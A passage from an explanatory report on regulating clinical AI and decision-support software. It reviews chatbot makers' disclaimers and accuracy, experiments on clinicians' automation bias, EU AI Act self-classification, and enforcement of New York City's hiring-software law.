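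The study is good evidence that a maker could not keep these two models outside the device definition with a prompt alone. It is weaker evidence about current products, because both models are now old and the researchers did not test other safeguards, such as a separate output filter. The FDA treats almost any advice in an emergency as device-like, so a model could pass the test only by withholding specific help. For example, a model that refused to mention adrenaline for anaphylaxis would have satisfied the prompt but been useless to the intern.

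The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

*Curbside Chatbots*, a larger test from November 2026, measured how often language models' responses acknowledged their limits. Researchers collected 35,055 responses from 41 models to questions about mental health cases, with the same cases written from the point of view of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of responses to caregivers and patients but in only 66% of responses to clinicians. A statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice appeared in 14% of responses to caregivers and patients and 6% of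 responses to clinicians.

A chatbot can reasonably leave out advice to see a psychiatrist when the user is one, but anyone can pose as a clinician by writing like one and will then see fewer warnings. Either way, a maker can't cite warnings in the answers as proof of a non-medical purpose when 89% of the answers had none.

Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorise language models for general decision support rather than for a single use. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Weissman added that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses. A narrow purpose is easier to assess. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc's language model product for managing type 2 diabetes, less than three months after the application.

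### What chatbot makers say about their products

Hundreds of thousands of US doctors use language models designed for clinical work, including products from OpenEvidence, Doximity and UpToDate (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT to verified US clinicians, and the publisher EBSCO offers Dyna AI. The makers say their products are medically useful but also state limits on their own responsibility.

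| Product | What the maker offers | What the maker disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | "accurate and efficient answers at the point of care" | Medical advice, diagnosis or treatment |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | Support for clinical work at the time of care | Replacing professional judgement |
| Dyna AI | Diagnostic tools and treatment options | Substituting for a professional's advice |

OpenEvidence's position is the hardest to defend. In 2025 its website described the product as an "experimental technology demonstrator", while its app store listing promotes it to health professionals for use during care. The MHRA would probably give little weight to the disclaimer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* is more consistent, since it openly describes clinical use and makes clinicians responsible for every decision. EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*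 likewise leave decisions to professionals. But the US exclusion depends on whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, and making them responsible by contract doesn't establish that they can.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models cannot meet that condition. A model's answer comes from a long calculation that no doctor can inspect, and any explanation it offers is just more generated text. A citation may be invented or may refer to a real study that does not support the claim. The argument about hidden calculations seems too strict, because a doctor can check a dose against a trial report however the software found it. The argument about citations is more serious, because doctors would have to open the sources to catch these errors, and many use a chatbot to avoid that work.

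The question is more pressing for consumer products, because US device law does not exclude software that advises patients. OpenAI and Anthropic state in their terms that ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that ChatGPT Health's real intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and that the FDA should regulate it as a device.

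### How accurate the chatbots are

Before release, physician advisers tested ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, according to OpenAI figures reported by TechTarget. About 4 in every 1,000 responses therefore fell short. OpenAI chose the advisers, and a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not recognise a wrong answer.

Specialised products have done worse than general-purpose models in independent comparisons. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that in a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on every evaluation, including one with real questions and clinician ratings. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians who did not know which system had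 produced each answer ranked ChatGPT-5 Thinking first in 96.4% of assessments, ahead of OpenEvidence and another medical product, Prof. Valmed. The same paper cites an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT-5 answered 3.8% of medical knowledge questions wrongly and OpenEvidence 10.4%.

However, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that OpenEvidence tended towards caution when advising how urgently a patient needed care (triage). They cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 51.6% of true emergencies. A specialised product may therefore be safer for one task and less accurate for another.

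The more accurate model on the knowledge tests was a general one that its maker had not designed as a clinical product. If a doctor uses it to choose a treatment, a regulator that looks only at the maker's stated purpose may have no medical product to assess.

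## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Exemptions for assistive software are based on the assumption that users will notice most of its errors. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians wrong advice. In experiments on electronic prescribing and on mammograms, most participants made errors when the software was wrong, although they could have checked its advice. But correct advice also prevents mistakes that people would otherwise make, so software can make care safer even if its users catch few of its errors.

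Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem because the software gave no warning).

### False alerts and missing alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The students handled three cases without software checks, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. In the faulty cases, the system didn't warn about the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one.

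| Share of cases in which students | No software | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. But when a faulty system failed to warn them, they missed more than three-quarters of the dangerous prescriptions, compared with about half when they knew that no software was checking their work.

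The students could have caught these errors by checking a standard Australian drug reference, which they could open from each alert or from the ordering screen. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference and believe it if the two disagreed. Experienced doctors would probably miss fewer dangerous prescriptions without software, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

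### Why people accept wrong advice

One explanation is that following advice saves effort. A doctor who trusts an alert doesn't have to look up the drug, which saves a lot of time over many prescriptions. But Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so making people open the evidence would not prevent those errors.

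Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes reliance as a balance between people's trust in the system and their confidence in their own judgement. In one study she reviews, physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. That is often sensible, but it means the doctors who most need help are also the least able to reject bad advice.

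According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), people are least likely to notice a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The paper adds that clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) lists workload, task complexity and lack of time among the conditions that affect the bias, and the FDA relies on similar reasoning when it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. But Lyell and colleagues interrupted students during some cases and gave them much more information in others, and neither change affected the bias. An interruption only weakly resembles an emergency, however, so this result doesn't show that doctors treating a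 stroke can review advice properly.

Another possibility is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from an initial answer, such as a diagnosis on the screen. Anchoring can also lead a doctor who has already formed a view to dismiss correct advice that contradicts it.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a doctor has reviewed advice or deferred to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A hospital's records would show the same change in both cases.

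People may respond to wrong advice from a human much as they do to wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### The evidence up to 2012

Goddard and colleagues screened 13,821 papers from health care, aviation and other fields, and found 74 that met their criteria. Few of those studies were designed to measure how wrong advice affects decisions, and much of the evidence came incidentally from research on other questions.

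Goddard's thesis pools four comparable medical studies, three on interpreting heart traces and one on checking orders for drug infusions. Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when software gave them wrong advice, and in 172 of 407 cases (42%) without the software. After allowing for differences between the studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Many participants would have made the same mistake without the software, so the wrong advice did not cause all 231 wrong decisions.

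In one of the four studies, computers misread heart traces. Of the 56 residents who saw a wrong reading, 17 recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it. Some patients could have had the procedure unnecessarily.

Other studies recorded people's answers before and after they consulted a system. In four of these, answers changed from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases. The systems corrected more errors than they caused. In one study, 6% of cases changed from right to wrong, but 12% gained the correct diagnosis. In another, 7% changed from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%.

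The review also found some support for three ways to reduce the bias: placing advice less prominently on the screen, showing how confident the system was in each piece of advice, and giving information instead of a recommendation. The last of these findings gives regulators some reason to apply lighter rules to software that informs than to software that recommends. The results for training and accountability were mixed. In two studies, making people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant. In another, telling people they were accountable had no effect, although those who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

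### Radiologists and experience

These were old systems, and their users were often inexperienced. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

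| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists could examine the image themselves.

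Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them and part from wrong suggestions misleading them. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

A newer experiment gives more reason for confidence in experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans alone. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment can't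 show that experts are immune to wrong advice.

Experts may find missing warnings harder to handle. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that trained readers, like the medical students, can take a missing prompt as reassurance.

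### Whether showing the basis of advice helps

The review criterion in the US device exclusion protects patients only if clinicians who see the basis for a recommendation can recognise bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested a closely related idea in a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

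The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They worked on two cases without AI and then on six with AI predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

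Working alone, the clinicians had an accuracy of 73.0%. The next table adds the changes reported in the trial to that figure.

| Type of model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

When the model was biased, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by only about two percentage points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2), which could easily have been chance. Even with explanations, clinicians who saw biased predictions were about nine points less accurate than they had been alone.

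According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These should have made the problem obvious, since a clinician who noticed that a model was diagnosing a lung problem from bone density had good reason to ignore it.

The trial is strong evidence against assuming that any explanation is enough, but it doesn't fully test the US criterion. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses X-rays, and a highlighted patch on an image is harder to judge than the studies and patient data that the FDA wants makers to disclose.

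The prescribing experiment is closer to what the FDA intends, because the students could open an authoritative reference that would have exposed the error. They still followed most of the false alerts. The US criterion requires software to make a review possible, but both experiments suggest that this alone may not lead to a good review.

Newer work on explanations is mostly discouraging too. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed patients before seeing a language model's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers on their diagnoses. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 7 to nearly 7,000, so the size of the harm is very uncertain.

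In another experiment, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Sánchez notes that a common type of explanation is an approximation that software calculates after making its prediction, and it may not reflect how the model reached the result. Such an explanation can persuade a doctor without helping the doctor judge whether the advice is right. It differs from a link to a clinical guideline, but a regulator that asks only for "the basis" of a recommendation could accept either.

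### Faulty advice from language models

The experiments before 2025 mostly used alerts, ratings or scores. A language model gives advice in fluent prose, and doctors can usually choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this situation with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

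The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

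Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with faulty advice. If these averages cover all six cases, the effect on the three cases with faulty advice must have been considerably larger, because the other three came with good advice.

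The physicians could choose whether to use the model, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Making its use optional answers one objection to the earlier experiments, which showed people the advice whether they wanted it or not.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that physicians were still vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training, which matters because training is one of the cheapest safeguards a maker can recommend. It can't show that training is useless because, as Sánchez observes, it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice, because it compared faulty advice only with error-free advice.

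*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study that compared 223 health professionals' decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made those decisions significantly less accurate than the ones they made without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. If so, a chatbot's diagnosis of a complicated case is especially risky, because checking it can take nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

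### How many errors reach patients

The prescribing experiment's figures can be used to estimate how many errors get past the software and its users together. Suppose doctors write 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, and the software fails to warn about 10% of them. If the doctors catch only 22% of those 100 errors, as the students did, 78 get through. The doctors also override 8.3% of the 900 correct warnings, which lets through another 75. In total, 153 dangerous prescriptions reach patients, compared with 491 without the software.

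The general formula for the share of dangerous prescriptions that get through is:

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)d

Here m is the share that the software misses, c is the share of those misses that people catch, and d is the share of correct warnings that people override. In the next table, c stays at 22.2% and d at 8.3%.

| Software misses | Missed by the software and the doctor | Flagged, but the doctor overrides | Total reaching patients per 1,000 |
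|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 75 | 153 |
| 40% | 311 | 50 | 361 |
| 70% | 545 | 25 | 570 |
| No software | – | – | 491 |

On these figures, the software helps unless it misses more than about 59% of the dangerous prescriptions. The original Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Detecting sepsis is a different task, but a prescribing tool that missed as large a share could do more harm than good, even though its correct warnings would all be useful.

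Automation bias causes errors even when the software is good. If the doctors had stayed as alert as the students were without software, they would have caught about half of the software's 100 misses, letting through 49 instead of 78. A doctor who caught 95% would let through only five. Still, the 29 errors that automation bias adds are few compared with the 338 that the software prevents.

The balance is much less favourable when correct advice adds little. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Clinicians would therefore do better without the model if more than about one prediction in five were as misleading as those of the biased model. With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain, but they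 suggest explanations can make a tool more useful overall even if they don't protect clinicians from its worst mistakes.

### Alerts that clinicians ignore

The calculation leaves out false alerts, which can make clinicians rely on the software too little. People who receive many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss important ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. Doctors override most drug alerts in ordinary use, and Goddard notes that researchers had studied the neglect of clinical decision support far more than over-reliance on it.

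This seems to contradict the students' willingness to obey false alerts, but they saw few alerts and had little time to tire of them. In a real hospital, most prescriptions are safe, so even a fairly accurate system produces many false alerts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous. Software that warns about 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones will produce 495 false alerts, more than five for each correct one.

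If the doctors dismissed half of all alerts without reading them, they would ignore 45 correct warnings and miss about eight of the ten errors that the software did not flag. At least 53 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions would then reach patients, despite hundreds of alerts. The students' unaided performance suggests that 49 would reach patients without the software.

Alert fatigue doesn't protect people from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Goddard describes research that separates how people respond to a system's warnings from how they respond to its signals that all is well. A nurse may learn to dismiss a sepsis alarm that goes off too often and still feel reassured when it stays silent. A maker therefore can't cite high override rates as proof that clinicians think independently.

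### Trials in which AI support improved care

The strongest evidence in favour of AI support comes from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the standard method, or with AI support. According to Sánchez's review, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

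The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which the readers had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

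Ordinary screening programmes have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while about the same share of women were called back for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that among 10,889 women at a Scottish screening centre, 11 cancers were found with AI in addition to the 106 found in routine screening.

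These findings are compatible with the laboratory results. The benefit comes largely from the AI pointing out cancers that readers would have overlooked, so readers may find more cancers overall even if they are worse at spotting the ones the AI misses. The argument for exempting assistive software, however, depends on people catching its errors, and the screening trials don't report how often readers did.

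The AI in the Swedish trial also did more than advise. According to Lund University, it marked suspicious findings and used risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The software therefore reduced human review for most women, and it took a large trial to show that this was safe.

Experiments on other images show a similar net benefit. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, which is fewer than 2 mistakes per 100 readings.

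### When people and AI do worse together

Screening may be especially suitable because the software marks a place on an image that a radiologist can quickly look at. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that the results are mixed across medicine as a whole.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though not necessarily worse than people alone. Combinations did best when people were better than the AI at the task, according to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work. A hospital with a very accurate system may therefore lose some of that accuracy by letting people override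 it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which physicians received difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

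This is a problem for the argument for lighter rules. Reviewers are most useful as a check when they know more than the software. But hospitals have the most reason to buy software for tasks it does better than their staff, and those are the tasks where staff are least able to tell which recommendations to reject.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. That benefit depends on the doctor and the AI judging each case separately. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may repeat its mistake, so a hospital that wants a second opinion could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's.

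Some newer language-model trials have also had better results than the one by Goh and colleagues. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have had AI training or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. It also reports signs of over-reliance in its own simulation.

### From the laboratory to ordinary work

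Most of the evidence of harm comes from written cases or test sets in which no patient could be hurt. Participants may take less care than they would with a real patient, or more care because they know researchers are watching. A written case also contains only the facts its author selected, whereas a doctor in a clinic who doubts a diagnosis can examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day.

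Hospitals have other checks too. A pharmacist may stop a dangerous prescription after both the software and the doctor have missed it, so fewer errors would reach patients than calculated. But this check helps only if the pharmacist does not rely on the same software.

The experiments also contain far more software errors than a good product would make. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases that one group saw, and Lyell and colleagues in a third. Goddard found that people tend to become complacent with systems that are highly but not perfectly reliable, so a clinician who sees one error a month may be less likely to catch it than a participant who sees several in an hour.

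An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how prolonged use of a system affects its users' skills. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would also have become less able to catch what the software missed.

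Clinicians also differ from the recruiters who would use software under the Article 6(3) exemption. A doctor who accepts bad advice may see the patient get worse, but a recruiter rarely finds out that a rejected applicant would have been good at the job. In research on hiring tools that BrainFacts also describes, showing users ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that they were responsible for the final decision did not.

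## How companies classify their own AI systems

Nobody can yet measure how often providers misuse the Article 6(3) exemption, because the high-risk rules for Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027. Researchers have watched practitioners classify their own systems and have classified other companies' systems from public descriptions. New York City's law on hiring software is a similar case, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. The research has found a good deal of confusion but has not produced a reliable misclassification rate.

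### Practitioners with a decision tool

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 people working in industry applied the final text of the Act. They built a web tool that led users through a decision tree, with questions on whether the Act applied, whether the system was prohibited, whether product law required an outside assessment, and whether the system had an Annex III use. Other questions covered the Article 6(3) conditions and profiling.

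Eleven practitioners first classified a system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. One system estimated voltage in local power grids, and another scanned live video from trains for fights. The researchers then revised the tool, and 67 other people used it alone. The tool recorded how long these participants spent on each question and which kinds of help they opened, and the participants filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

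Users in the first group often could not tell whether their software met the Act's definition of an AI system. The term "safety component" also confused users, partly because the Act defines it differently from EU machinery law. An engineer who knows the machinery definition can misclassify a system without noticing. Several people misread the questions on prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for.

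One of the main difficulties for users was knowing whether any of 20 EU product laws covered their product and, if so, whether that law required an outside assessment. In the second group, 21 of the 67 people reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about these laws.

Users opened definitions and worked examples most often, while references to the legal text were the least useful. Only 9% clicked to get an expert's contact details, but in the questionnaire users valued having an expert available more than any other kind of help. Users were more confident when they could clearly describe what the system did, for whom and in what setting. Only half of the first group felt confident about using the tool by themselves, even though the researchers had sometimes answered their questions.

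All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. The paper does not name the company, but all three researchers list Siemens as an affiliation. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that people working without their company's lawyers resemble the staff of a small firm. This argument is only partly convincing, because employees of a large industrial group probably know more about product law than the founders of a recruitment start-up. None of the 11 systems in the first group dealt with recruitment or credit.

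The study shows where honest mistakes are likely but not how common they are, because it measured difficulty and confidence and did not report how many people reached the right answer.

### Classifications from public descriptions

Experts also struggle to classify other companies' systems. For *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI reviewed 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study's chapter on unclear cases covers critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

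The review was based on the drafts under discussion in March 2023, before negotiators agreed on the four conditions in Article 6(3). Some of the unclear cases might be easier to decide under the final law, but it also raises new questions, such as whether a task is preparatory.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covered 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German AI start-ups. Software collected descriptions of these uses from the web, five language models voted on the risk class of each, and two human reviewers checked the results. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use but could not classify 69 of them. It classified 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk.

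The institute contrasts this share with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the institute's figure is the share of companies with at least one high-risk application, not the share of applications. If each of the 142 start-ups had only one high-risk use, those uses would be about 6% of all the uses in the study, which is within the Commission's range.

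The institute did not consider whether Article 6(3) would exempt any of the systems, because the Commission had not yet published its draft guidelines. The 25.4% is therefore the share before any exemptions, and the study does not show how many providers could properly claim one.

A short description of an AI system is often not enough to classify it. Software that plans shifts from the expected number of customers might be low-risk, but the same kind of software could be high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. A company may not mention on its website which data its software uses, and an authority reading a short register entry could have the same problem.

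### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software, but the law does not require the software to pass the test.

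Under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision in any of these cases:

- The employer relies on its score, ranking or other simplified output alone.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors, including a human decision.

If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and work experience 25%, the law applies. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 34% and raises experience to 31%, the interview has the most weight and the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

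The AI Act works similarly, but a different party decides whether the rules apply. In New York, the employer decides, based on how it uses the software. Under Article 6(3), the provider decides, based mostly on what it intends the software to do. In both cases, outsiders cannot easily check a claim that a person makes the real decision.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, researchers trained 155 students to look for the required documents as job applicants would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

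The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software is out of scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, or put its audit where the students did not find it. It might also not know about the law, or have decided to withhold an unfavourable audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

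The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. All 23 may be right, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

The published audits were suspiciously good. They compare the software's selection rates for different groups, and US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had withdrawn a published audit with low ratios before the students began their search. Publishing a bad result can invite a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost an employer more than breaking the disclosure law.

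### Two years of enforcement

City officials have not done much better at finding breaches. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible city agency had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

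The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems that the agency had missed, according to the vendor article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, city staff directed only three correctly.

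More thorough reviews of published audits would still miss employers that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, and applicants cannot complain about software they do not know is being used. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and more reviews on its own initiative. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

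### When a wrong exemption pays

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose how to measure risk so that their systems are placed in a lower risk class. The Commission's draft guidelines leave less room for this under Article 6(3) because they require no separate risk assessment. But a provider can still choose how to describe its software's task.

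For a provider that considers only money, a wrong claim to the exemption pays if:

C > p × (F + L)

C is the compliance cost the provider saves, p is the chance that an authority detects the wrong claim, F is the fine, and L is the provider's other losses from detection, including the cost of complying late and the sales lost in the meantime.

A 2021 study for the European Commission, which the appliedAI Institute for Europe cites, estimated the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product from a company with 50 employees.

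The table applies these figures to a small provider with a turnover of €5 million, using the lower compliance cost, and a large one with a turnover of €1 billion, using the higher cost. The maximum fine for both is 3% of worldwide turnover. The lost sales, €200,000 and €2 million respectively, are assumptions. The rows without a fine cover a provider that an authority believes acted in good faith.

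| Provider | Cost saved (C) | Fine (F) | Other losses (L) | Wrong claim pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, maximum fine | €216,000 | €150,000 | €416,000 | 38% |
| Small, no fine | €216,000 | None | €416,000 | 52% |
| Large, maximum fine | €319,000 | €30 million | €2,319,000 | 1% |
| Large, no fine | €319,000 | None | €2,319,000 | 14% |

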